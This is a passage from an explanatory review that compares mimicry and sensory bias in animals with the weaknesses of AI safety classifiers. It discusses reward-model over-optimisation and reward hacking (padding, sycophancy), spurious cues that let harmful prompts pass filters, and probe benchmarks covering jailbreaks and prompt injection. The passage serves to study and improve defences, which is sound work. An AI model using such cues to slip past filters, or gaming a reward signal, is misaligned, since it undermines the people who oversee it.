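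Biases like these may also explain why signals become exaggerated. Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *The evolution of signal form*, considered a rival explanation, that senders exaggerate signals because receivers learn exaggerated ones faster. They argued that this works only if senders are related or if the same sender and receiver meet repeatedly. Otherwise, an exaggerated signal reduces its sender's fitness while other senders benefit from what the receiver has learned. Their simulations, in which senders evolved alongside neural-network receivers, supported receiver bias as the better explanation for such exaggeration.

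Fuller (2009), in *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model*, found less support for a related idea, that a preference for food of a certain colour leads to a preference for mates of that colour. When she selected simulated networks for both preferences, the two evolved independently. When she selected for food preference alone, mating preference shifted in the same direction, but only slightly and inconsistently. A bias may help a new signal arise without determining how it later evolves, because selection can still alter the receiver.

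### Supernormal stimuli and sensory traps

A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated version of a natural stimulus that gets a stronger response than the original. Yellow surfaces have this effect on many plant-eating insects. Preferring yellow is useful to sap-feeders such as aphids, because young and ageing leaves are yellower than mature ones and tend to have more soluble nitrogen in their sap. An insect that always chooses the yellower leaf usually eats better, but the same preference also draws it to even yellower things that aren't leaves.

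Tagawa and colleagues measured this for their yellow-green sundew. They estimated how attractive a surface should be from the ratio of green to blue receptor excitation, calculated for an aphid's eye. The ratio averaged 2.90 for the sundew's traps and 2.49 for the surrounding grasses and sedges. It was 1.47 for green cards, 2.19 for yellow-green cards and 3.24 for yellow cards. The researchers put out 14 sets of cards in each colour over two days and caught 792 arthropods, not counting ants. Catches of hemipterans rose with the ratio across these three colours. White cards were the brightest but caught no more hemipterans than green ones, so brightness can't explain the result. Flies showed no clear colour preference.

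The cards are better evidence of the attraction than of its importance to the plant. Hemipterans made up 68.1% of the sundew's identifiable prey in September 2024 but only 30.7% a year later. The number of hemipterans caught per plant also fell, while the number of flies did not, which suggests that fewer hemipterans were around, but Tagawa and colleagues did not count the local insects. The cards were also wider than the plant's leaves, and the study used one aphid's eye to represent the vision of several insect groups.

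The signal that gets the strongest response may not be the best one for the sender. The sundew, for example, is less yellow than it could be, perhaps because yellow has drawbacks. A leaf with less chlorophyll photosynthesises less. Yellow also attracts hoverflies, which are important pollinators of sundews, so a yellower trap might catch the insects the plant needs to reproduce.

The mud pillars that male fiddler crabs of the species *Uca beebei* sometimes build beside their burrows are a sensory trap. A female looking for a mate has to cross open ground between burrows, where predators can catch her more easily. Crabs in the open tend to run to upright objects, such as the breathing roots of mangroves, and hide behind them. A pillar draws the female for the same reason, bringing her close to the male who built it. It only has to resemble a hiding place well enough to trigger this response,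 which would exist even if males had never built pillars. The female may benefit too, since she can watch less for predators and spend longer assessing the male.

### Responses that animals don't have to learn

Some biases are present soon after birth. Young domestic chicks attend to objects that move upwards, which may help them find living things, because unsupported lifeless objects fall. In *Neural correlates of innate preference for upward motion*, Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2026) looked for the neurons involved. They first trained chicks to watch a screen showing only stationary discs, giving food after red discs but not green ones. They then moved the discs up or down while tracking the chicks' posture and recording from 213 neurons in a brain region that combines information from several senses.

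The chicks raised their heads when a disc moved up, even if it was green and had never brought food. They did not react to green discs moving down. They did raise their heads for red discs moving down, though less than for red discs moving up, so the movement seems to express attention and not just an attempt to follow the disc. Their responses to upward and downward movement began to differ 340 milliseconds after the disc appeared.

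Of the 213 neurons, 40 were sensitive to the direction of motion, and 31 of those responded more strongly to upward motion. A statistical classifier could identify the direction from the activity of these 40 neurons with over 80% accuracy. The neurons came from only two chicks, and because the birds were a week old, experience may have shaped their responses. But an earlier experiment had found the same preference in newly hatched chicks. Pigeons, owls and crows have more neurons tuned to downward motion, perhaps because they fly and chickens mostly stay on the ground. A signal built around upward motion might therefore attract a chick but have little effect on a crow.

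People can also exploit an animal's biases deliberately. In *Biologically inspired warning patterns deter a passerine* (2026), wild-caught great tits saw turbine blades on a screen in three existing designs and a new one based on the warning colours of animals. The birds were less likely to approach patterned blades than plain white ones, and slower when they did. The new design had the strongest effect. Great tits have no evolutionary history with wind turbines, but these birds may have learned to avoid wasps, so the result doesn't show whether their aversion was unlearned or generalised from that experience.

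### Optimising against a reward model

A learned filter also responds to inputs unlike any in its training data. The simple classifier described earlier calculates a score from *w* · *e* for any embedding *e*. The lowest harm score goes to whichever embedding lies furthest in the direction opposite to *w*, not to a typical harmless message. In this respect a linear classifier is more like the person who follows a rule than like the pigeon, because its response doesn't peak and then decline as the input becomes more extreme.

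The clearest measurements of what happens when someone searches for such inputs come from reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. A reward model learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. The score is only a proxy for what people want, and in reward-model over-optimisation it keeps rising past some point while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls.

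Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton established the basic pattern in 2022. Since nobody can ask people to judge millions of answers, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its choices. They then optimised a chatbot against the proxies and tracked its gold score. The score first rose with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained chatbot and its starting point, then declined. This divergence measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed.

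A toy calculation in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows how the rise and fall can happen. The proxy overrates two poor outputs that are rare at first. Early optimisation shifts probability mainly to outputs that are both good and highly scored, and the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67. With more optimisation, the overrated outputs take over and the true reward drops to 0.40. A more restricted method, which stays close to the starting point, stops at a true reward of 0.60 against this proxy. The restriction gives little protection against a second proxy, which overrates an output that is already common and so is close to the starting point. There, the restricted method ends with a proxy score of 0.87 but a true reward of only 0.04.

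More training data allows more optimisation, but the return is poor. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for an idealised model that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ √(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting point can't raise the limit, because the data contain no more information about which answers are good. If *p* is one in a hundred, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the logarithm from 8.7 to 11.0 and the ceiling on the gain by only about 12%.

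Aouad and colleagues checked the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The square-root-of-logarithm form explained 97 to 99% of the variation and fitted better than linear or square-root growth. It also held for training sets with noisy preferences. But the gold model's score is also learned, and any errors it shares with the proxies would not show up as over-optimisation.

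Over-optimisation can happen without any change to the chatbot if someone generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This is closer to what a person does when trying variations on a filter. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with 800 prompts and 12,600 answers to each. The problem was worse when the proxy was trained on less data or noisier labels. As the number of answers grew, true reward rose and then fell in some cases and fell from the outset in others. In still others, it fell or stayed flat and then rose again at very large numbers of answers.

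*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padding, excessive agreement with the user and made-up reasoning as signs of over-optimised answers. Padding resembles the yellow card. Longer answers are often more complete, so length correlates with approval in the training data, and a reward model that has learned this can give too high a score to an answer that is longer than anyone would want.

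Retraining the reward model on the optimised answers helps, much as a bird corrects its mistakes by eating harmless insects. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain that optimisation moves a chatbot's answers away from those the reward model was trained on, which makes its scores less reliable. They repeatedly collected preferences on the chatbot's latest answers, retrained the reward model and optimised again. Over-optimisation decreased, especially when they kept the data from every earlier round, but for most methods the quality gains shrank after three rounds. After four rounds, a little over-optimisation remained with every method. The models were small, with 410 million parameters in the chatbot.

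### How this differs from copying harmless material

Disguising a harmful request as a harmless one requires knowing what harmless requests look like. Someone who can see a filter's score, or just whether each attempt did better than the last, can optimise against it without that knowledge, and may end up with something that resembles no ordinary request.

The two methods also put inputs in different places in a model's internal representations. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) examined these representations in a specially designed reward model, using 15 datasets and answers from four language models. Over-optimised answers were prominent outliers, while normally trained answers stayed close to those of the chatbot before optimisation. A good copy of a harmless request would lie among the harmless requests, so it would not be an outlier.

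Reward models are therefore an imperfect guide to filters. A developer optimising against a reward model usually pushes the score as high as the limit on *K* allows. A sender trying to pass a filter can stop as soon as the harm score falls below the threshold τ, perhaps while the input still looks ordinary. The sender must also keep the harmful purpose intact, which rules out many of the inputs with the lowest scores. The experiments show that learned scores have errors beyond their training data and that optimisation can find them, but they don't measure how far from ordinary inputs a sender would have to move to pass a filter.

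The two methods can be hard to tell apart from a single input, just as a yellow-green trap might exploit a general liking for yellow or imitate one particular food plant. To distinguish them, Tagawa and colleagues propose identifying the likely food plant, making artificial leaves that resemble it to different degrees, and testing which ones the insects respond to. If the response depends on resemblance to that plant, the trap is a mimic. If any surface with a high green-to-blue ratio works, the resemblance doesn't matter. Researchers could test a filter in a similar way by altering an input until it matches a known kind of harmless message, then continuing in the same direction. A harm score that is lowest at the match would suggest mimicry, while one that keeps falling beyond it would suggest a bias in the filter.

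## How safety classifiers learn spurious cues

A filter can learn a shortcut, such as treating politeness as a sign of harmlessness, even when nothing has gone wrong in its training. Training only adjusts the filter to predict the labels it is given, and a shortcut may predict them very well.

### When a cue outweighs the content

Suppose that harmful and harmless items are equally common in the training data and that each item has two features. One reflects its content, such as whether the text asks for something dangerous, and matches the label 90% of the time. The other is a cue such as tone, which matches the label 99% of the time. Suppose also that the features are independent within each class, so a harmful item with a misleading tone is no more likely than other harmful items to have misleading content.

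The best classifier for these data adds up the evidence as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that an item is harmful. (In the simple filter described earlier, the sum *w* · *e* + *b* is a log-odds.) Because the classes are equal, the total starts at zero. Content that points to harm adds ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, and a cue that points to safety subtracts ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60. When the two conflict, the total is

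2.20 − 4.60 = −2.40

and the probability of harm is 1 / (1 + exp(2.40)), or about 8%. A harmful item with the "safe" cue therefore looks harmless to the filter. For the training data, 8% is the correct answer, because 11 out of every 12 items with this combination of features really are harmless.

With a threshold of 0.5, the cue decides every case because 4.60 outweighs 2.20. The classifier is right 99% of the time, both on training data and on new data from the same sources, and it would do just as well if it ignored the content. Its accuracy drops only when the cue stops predicting the label. If half of the harmful items and half of the safe ones have the cue, accuracy falls to 50%. If everyone who sends harmful material adopts the "safe" cue, the classifier misses all of it. A classifier that used only the content would still catch 90% of harmful items in both situations, but it would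 have scored only 90% on the original test, so a developer choosing by test results would have rejected it.

### Availability and predictivity

In this example the classifier relies on the cue because it is the better predictor. A neural network can also rely on a cue that is a worse predictor but easier to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it agrees with the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). The two correspond closely to reliability and salience in birds, although *Sometimes less is more* (2026) points out that availability is much harder to define mathematically.

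Hermann and colleagues created artificial data in which they could control how predictive and how available each feature was. A core feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and a shortcut feature agreed equally often or less. They mixed the two into a list of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by giving it a larger scale. After training networks on 3,200 examples, they measured how much more each network relied on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier would. The networks favoured the more available feature when both were equally predictive, and they favoured a sufficiently available shortcut even when it was the worse predictor. This bias was stronger in deeper networks.

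The same thing happened with pictures. In one test, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, and an image classifier relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less predictive. In another, classifiers learned to tell water birds from land birds in photographs whose backgrounds usually matched the bird. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the classifiers more accurate on birds whose backgrounds didn't match.

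Linear models showed little of this bias, and for an idealised network Hermann and colleagues proved that the linear version has none. With a common nonlinear unit, the network relies more on feature 1 than on feature 2 when

*a*₁μ₁ > *a*₂μ₂

where *a* is a feature's availability and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. For a predictivity of 90%, μ is about 1.28. A shortcut that is four times as available needs a μ of only 0.32 to match it, which means agreeing with the label about 63% of the time. The proof depends on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

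Many safety classifiers are linear, but this gives them limited protection against spurious cues because the large nonlinear model that supplies their embeddings has already made some features prominent and left others faint. A faint feature needs a large weight to have much effect, and developers commonly penalise large weights to prevent overfitting.

### Simple rules and the amount of data

Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn the simplest rule that fits the data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an example from a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues. Each image had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their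 answers. Larger networks and several standard training methods made no difference.

This is much like overshadowing in birds and may have a similar explanation. Once the network can predict the label from the digit, little error remains to drive learning about the photograph. However, the weaker cue may not be lost completely. *From the Loss Landscape* reports that networks generally do respond to the photographs if one considers only the strongest components of what they have learned. The great tits likewise remembered a pattern they did not use in their first choice.

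The comparison with birds has limits. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a bird that keeps meeting conflicting cues eventually relies on the more reliable one. Hermann and colleagues' linear models behaved similarly, but their nonlinear networks kept favouring the available feature even though the training data contained many conflicts. Availability and predictivity are also hard to separate completely. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label.

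More data can correct a shortcut, but only under certain conditions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The learner chooses the rule *p* with the lowest total cost,

*L*(*p*) + *N* · *D*(*p*)

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* is the number of training examples and *D* is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's errors cost. Suppose that a shortcut takes 200 bits to describe and a rule based on content takes 5,000, but that the content rule saves 0.4 bits per example. The content rule becomes cheaper after 4,800 / 0.4 = 12,000 examples. In the log-odds example, by contrast, the cue is the better predictor. If it is also the simpler rule, no amount of data from the same sources will make the learner switch.

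A very large dataset can even make the learner perform worse. With enough examples, it can learn complicated signals that reveal which source an item came from, and these signals may be useless for items from a new source. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with a simple spurious cue, the digit's colour, and a complicated one, a watermark drawn from a set specific to each source. The networks moved from one kind of rule to another as the theory predicted.

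### Testing on a dataset the probe has never seen

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much spurious cues affect probes that detect malicious prompts. The benchmark combined 18 public datasets, totaling about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% were malicious. The malicious prompts included plain requests for harmful material; jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training; prompt injections, which plant instructions in text the model will read, such as an email; and attempts to extract hidden information, such as a password. The probes were linear classifiers that read a model's activations at the end of the user's message.

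Researchers usually test a probe with cross-validation. They pool the prompts from all the datasets, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Every dataset then contributes to both training and testing, so the probe can score well by recognising where a prompt came from. This is particularly easy when a dataset's prompts are all harmful or all harmless, as they were in 11 of these datasets. If every message from an archive of company emails is harmless, anything that identifies the archive also predicts the label.

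Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. The researcher trains the probe on all the datasets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin compared the two methods by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

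| Model that the probe reads | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ranked 4 in 1,000 pairs wrongly under cross-validation and 88 in 1,000 on unseen datasets. Results also varied widely between datasets. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in one unseen dataset of prompt injections but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in another dataset. The Qwen-3.5-2B probe detected none of the same injections. On the company emails, which were all harmless, the Llama probe's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 82.6% when it had not trained on any of them, possibly because most of the emails left in the training data contained attacks.

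To find out which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that converts activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, that are easier to interpret. Each feature *j* in the list has a weight *w*ⱼ in the full classifier and a weight *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ in the classifier trained without dataset *i*. The feature's retention is

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ

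A feature has a retention near 1 if its weight barely changes no matter which dataset is removed. If removing one dataset cuts the weight from 2.0 to 0.06, retention is 0.03, even if the weight stays stable when any other dataset is removed. A negative value means that the feature switched from indicating harm to indicating safety, or the reverse.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 28% of Llama's 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts, as were 44% of Gemma's. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the Llama figure from 14% to 56%. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts fired noticeably more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so someone looking only at firing rates would have mistaken them for real signs of an attack.

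The activations contain enough information for such shortcuts. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset from the autoencoder features was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. But this doesn't prove that shortcuts cause the drop in AUC, and Fomin does not claim that they do. Removing Llama's 14 shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features carried similar information. Some of the drop may come from kinds of attack that were missing from the probe's training data.

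Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. They included giving more weight to small datasets, balancing the classes and training the probe to remove information about a prompt's source dataset from its internal features. The remedies changed overall performance by amounts ranging from a loss of 1.75 percentage points to a gain of 0.7. The largest loss came from deleting the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the dataset, whereas deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions used to identify a prompt's source therefore seem to overlap with those used to detect harm, which makes it difficult to remove one kind of information without damaging the other.

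The probes were still useful. At Llama Guard's false-alarm rate of 3%, the Llama probe detected 60.4% of the injections hidden in outside material, compared with 27.4% for Llama Guard. Llama Guard was much better at detecting plain harmful requests. Leave-one-dataset-out testing is weak evidence of how the probes would perform against senders who adapt to the filter, because the unseen prompts were written without reference to the probe.

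### Phrasing, trigger words and position

An earlier study, *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), found a much steeper drop. It trained each probe on one harmless and one harmful dataset. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but detected between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unseen harmful collections. Fomin trained probes on many more datasets, which probably explains much of the difference, since a cue that identifies one source is less useful when there are many.

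To find the cues, Wang and colleagues then had a language model replace the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. A question about making a weapon might become one about making bread. The probes flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless questions. When the researchers rephrased harmless questions from two of the datasets, the probes classified 83 to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of questions in the harmful datasets. They had also learned individual words, and wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of a set of safe prompts that contained alarming vocabulary.

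Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found that some filters for prompt injection reject harmless prompts because they contain words common in attacks. When the researchers removed those words from 113 harmless prompts, one filter's false-alarm rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, and another's from 11.5% to 1.7%. A third filter rejected 87.6% of the prompts with the words and 86.7% without them, so the words do not explain most of its errors.

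Position can also be a cue, since injected instructions often come after the legitimate ones in a prompt. Li and colleagues gave harmless exam questions, two at a time, to a version of Llama 3 trained to resist injection. It refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. The original model refused 0.5% of the first and 4% of the second.

### Identity terms and dialect

The best-documented spurious cues in toxicity filters are words for groups of people. Abusive comments often mention the groups they attack, so a filter can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) traces this finding to 2018, when researchers showed that these words become false signals if they appear disproportionately in abusive training examples.

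Commercial filters still had the problem in 2024, when Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five moderation services (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). In one test, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people as toxic, although 200 were harmless, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of them. The services also missed much of the hate speech that uses coded language without naming a group. On a dataset of mostly implicit hate, Google's Perspective service wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless statements but missed 75.4% of hateful ones.

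In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (September 2026), Wang and Song tested four newer language models as hate-speech classifiers. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless items) above 95% on the full benchmark. Their false alarms there differed between groups, mainly because the benchmark includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. These differences largely disappeared on 421 sentence templates in which only the named group changed.

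Miss rates still differed between groups. Wang and Song compared each group's miss rate with the average for the other six groups on the same sentences. The rate for women was 8.3 percentage points above that average in one model and 4.4 points above it in another. When these models missed a hateful sentence about women, they often described it as personal dislike, yet they described the same sentence about another group as an attack on a protected group. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. The templates have been public since 2021 and the models may have been trained on them, so results on new sentences could be worse.

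Dialect can also act as a spurious cue. *Harm Is Behavioural* describes a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the bias came from the human labels, since annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its author's likely dialect. Retraining on more labels of the same kind would not remove that part of the bias.

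*Not Safe for All* (2026) found that dialect still affects the safety filters of image generators. The researchers translated 4,616 prompts from Standard American English into five other dialects, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. In these dialects, one text filter wrongly flagged more harmless prompts, while OpenAI's moderation filter missed more harmful ones. Tests with misspelled prompts suggested that the filters were responding to the dialects themselves and not just to unfamiliar spelling.

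### Written words in images

Image embeddings have a comparable weakness. CLIP, the model used in the captioned-image filter described earlier, learned from pictures paired with text from the internet. Words in a picture often appear in its caption too, so they predict the caption well and are easy for the model to use. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI showed that CLIP correctly identified an apple but classified it as an iPod when it had a handwritten label reading "iPod". They called this a typographic attack.

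A filter built on such embeddings can inherit the weakness even if its own training data contain no misleading labels. But the apple test involved naming objects, so it doesn't show how often written words change a safety filter's decisions.

### When the embeddings change

A classifier's weights also depend on the model that produces its embeddings. If a developer updates that model, the same sentence may get a different list of numbers, and the old weights may no longer fit. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated this problem in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (March 2026). They trained linear toxicity classifiers on embeddings of online comments, using a balanced set of 10,000 comments for training and testing, then altered the test embeddings without retraining the classifiers.

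The AUC started at 0.85 to 0.90. Changes with a magnitude σ below 0.01 barely lowered it, but changes above about 0.02 lowered it to around 0.5, no better than chance. The classifiers' average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. Random changes can push *w* · *e* + *b* far onto the wrong side of zero, so the classifier can be wrong and still give an extreme score. A developer who monitored only average confidence might not notice the failure.

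The changes were larger than they sound. In Sahoo and colleagues' main formula, σ is the typical change in each of 896 numbers, so a σ of 0.02 gives a total change with a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6. Because the original embedding has a length of 1, this is a rotation of about 31°, rather than the roughly 1° they describe. The study also reports a collapse when the same vector is added to every embedding. That is surprising, because such a shift changes all the scores by nearly the same amount and should leave their ranking, and therefore the AUC, almost unchanged.

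The study did not test any real model update, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may alter embeddings in other ways. Its comparison between ordinary and instruction-tuned models is also hard to interpret, because the instruction-tuned model had several times as many parameters. The results show that a classifier can be confident when it is wrong, but not how often updates cause this. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier with every update and checking it on newly labelled examples, which would reveal errors that are not apparent from its confidence scores.

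## Setting the threshold between misses and false alarms

Even a filter that has learned the right cues makes mistakes, because some harmful items look milder than some harmless ones. The threshold determines whether it more often misses harmful items or flags harmless ones. Predators face a similar choice, since a bird that refuses anything slightly wasp-like avoids stings but loses meals. Mimicry researchers analyse this trade-off with signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar.

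### The best threshold

The theory starts from four possible outcomes and their payoffs. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* describes them for an animal that may be near a predator. Fleeing uses energy whether or not the predator is there. Staying risks injury or death if it is there, but lets the animal keep feeding if it isn't. Because the animal's evidence is uncertain, its best policy is to flee when the evidence passes a threshold that depends on the payoffs and on how common predators are.

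Let *x* be a filter's harm score before the filter converts it to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the scores of harmless items follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1), and those of harmful items follow N(*d*′,1). The distance between the means, *d*′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the score separates the two kinds of item. When *d*′ is 0, the score is useless, and when it is 3, the curves overlap only in their tails.

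At any score *x*, the harmful curve is exp(*d*′*x* − *d*′²/2) times as high as the harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when this ratio exceeds

β = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) · (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where *p* is the share of items that are harmful. Taking logarithms turns this into a threshold, so the best rule is to block an item if

*x* > *d*′/2 + ln(β)/*d*′

The first term is the midpoint between the two means. The second raises the threshold when harmful items are rare or false alarms are serious, and lowers it when misses are serious.

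Suppose that *d*′ is 3 and that one item in a thousand is harmful. If a miss costs 999 times as much as a false alarm, the rarity of harm and its cost cancel out. β is then 1, the threshold is 1.5 and both error rates are 6.7%. In a million items, the filter catches about 933 of the 1,000 harmful ones but blocks about 66,700 harmless ones, so only one blocked item in 73 is harmful.

If the two errors are equally bad, β is 999 and the threshold rises to 3.8. The filter then blocks only about 70 harmless items in a million, but it lets through 79% of the harmful ones. It makes about 860 mistakes in total, not many fewer than the 1,000 there would be with no filter. Even so, no other threshold on that score would produce fewer mistakes.

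A spurious cue makes the trade-off much worse. Suppose every harmful item acquires a cue that the filter associates with safety, which lowers their mean score from 3 to 1. At the old threshold of 1.5, the filter misses 69% of harmful items. Its operator could restore the old miss rate by lowering the threshold to −0.5, but the filter would then block 69% of harmless items.

| Situation | *d*′ | Threshold | Misses | False alarms |
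|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 999 times as much | 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Equal costs | 3 | 3.8 | 79% | 0.007% |
| Cue added, threshold unchanged | 1 | 1.5 | 69% | 6.7% |
| Cue added, old miss rate restored | 1 | −0.5 | 6.7% | 69% |
| Cue added, best threshold if a miss costs 999 times as much | 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 31% |

If only a tenth of harmful items carry the cue, the overall miss rate at the old threshold rises from 6.7% to just 13%. An operator who watches only the average could overlook a cue that gets most of the harmful items carrying it past the filter.

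### Why a crude resemblance can be enough

The same rule explains how crude mimics might survive. For a bird deciding whether to attack, the wasp is the harmful item and the hoverfly the harmless one, so *d*′ measures how different the hoverfly looks from the wasp. The hoverfly benefits from false alarms, in which the bird mistakes it for a wasp and leaves it alone. Suppose that wasps outnumber hoverflies by ten to one and that a sting harms the bird ten times as much as a lost meal. β is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the bird's best threshold is low enough to protect even poor mimics.

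| Distance from the original, *d*′ | Mimics rejected if β = 1 | Mimics rejected if β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 31% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 16% | 90% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 51% |

Halving a mimic's distance from the original, from 1 to 0.5, adds 9 percentage points of protection when β is 1, but almost none when β is 0.01, where birds already leave the mimic alone. Under the relaxed selection hypothesis, natural selection therefore stops improving a mimic before the likeness is perfect if the originals are dangerous enough. This is one of seven groups of explanations for imperfect mimicry that McLean and Herberstein list.

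Cuckoo eggs and harmful requests are mimics that do harm themselves, but rarity still helps them, because a small *p* raises the threshold. The counterpart of the dangerous wasp is an original that the receiver loses a lot by rejecting, such as a host's own egg or a paying customer's request. In both kinds of mimicry, a crude mimic is safest when it is rare and when mistaking an original for a mimic does the receiver serious harm.

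These results assume that the receiver knows how harmful each kind of mistake is and what the proportions are, or behaves as if it did. The great tits in the Cambridge wood were warier of insects that were more likely to be wasps, as the theory predicts, but a test of relaxed selection also has to vary how harmful a mistake is.

### Raising the cost of one error

Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, had 30 staff and students at the University of Lincoln play predators in a computer game where the prey were small rectangles of blue and yellow pixels. Each pixel in the originals had a 50% chance of being blue. In the mimics, that chance varied from 20% to 80%, so some mimics looked just like originals and others were plainly too blue or too yellow.

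After studying 36 labelled examples of each kind, participants saw 30 rectangles one at a time and chose to attack or skip each one. They earned a point for attacking a mimic. If they attacked an original, they lost a point and set off a wristband. The wristband gave a randomly chosen group a mild electric shock, similar to the static shock from a car door, and only vibrated for the others.

People who risked a shock left cruder mimics alone than the other participants did. On a scale from 0 to 30, the mimics they left alone differed from the original by an average of 5.6 percentage points of blue more. They also took longer to attack prey that looked like originals, which in nature might give a mimic time to escape, but they took no longer than the others to decide to skip.

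Pike and Burman predicted that shocks would make people avoid originals more often, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Participants avoided 93.3% of originals overall, which left little room for improvement. A lower threshold would affect borderline mimics more than originals that people already recognised, so this result doesn't count strongly against the theory. The experiment shows that a harsher penalty can shift a receiver's threshold enough to protect cruder mimics, but not how often this happens in nature, where a predator has to discover the penalties for itself and may be hungry.

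The standard theory treats each payoff as a fixed change in lifetime fitness, but hunger can change the payoffs. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* also considers animals whose energy reserves are running down. Losing a meal does more harm to a starving bird, so its best threshold for rejecting prey is higher and a crude mimic is less safe.

Evidence from animals is mixed. Pike and Burman describe an earlier experiment in which wild birds that had met very distasteful originals later rejected cruder mimics than did birds that had met mildly distasteful ones. However, the birds saw all the prey at once, whereas predators usually meet prey one after another. In a later experiment, great tits ate artificial prey treated with a bitter drug at one of two strengths. The more bitter originals survived better. The effect on mimics was in the predicted direction but was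 not statistically significant. A study of salamanders found no relationship between how toxic the originals were and how closely the mimics resembled them.

Pike and Burman suggest that the penalties in some of these studies were too low, since birds will tolerate bitter food but a wasp sting can interfere with their foraging. That might explain the results for great tits, but not for the salamanders, whose toxicity varied considerably. It also doesn't explain why Kikuchi and Dornhaus's bumblebees did not respond to a higher penalty.

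In a computer simulation in *From Cues to Signals*, unreliable mimicry was less of a handicap when the original was more poisonous, at least at the lower end of the range. Prey could evolve to mimic poisonous species. In one version predators perceived the false signal only 10% of the time, and in another they always did. Mimicry of the least poisonous species was 58% as common in the first version as in the second, and the figure rose to 73% for species at the next level of poison. This is only indirect evidence about imperfect mimicry, because a disguise that works one time in ten is not quite the same as one that always looks slightly wrong.

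### Defences that also hit harmless birds

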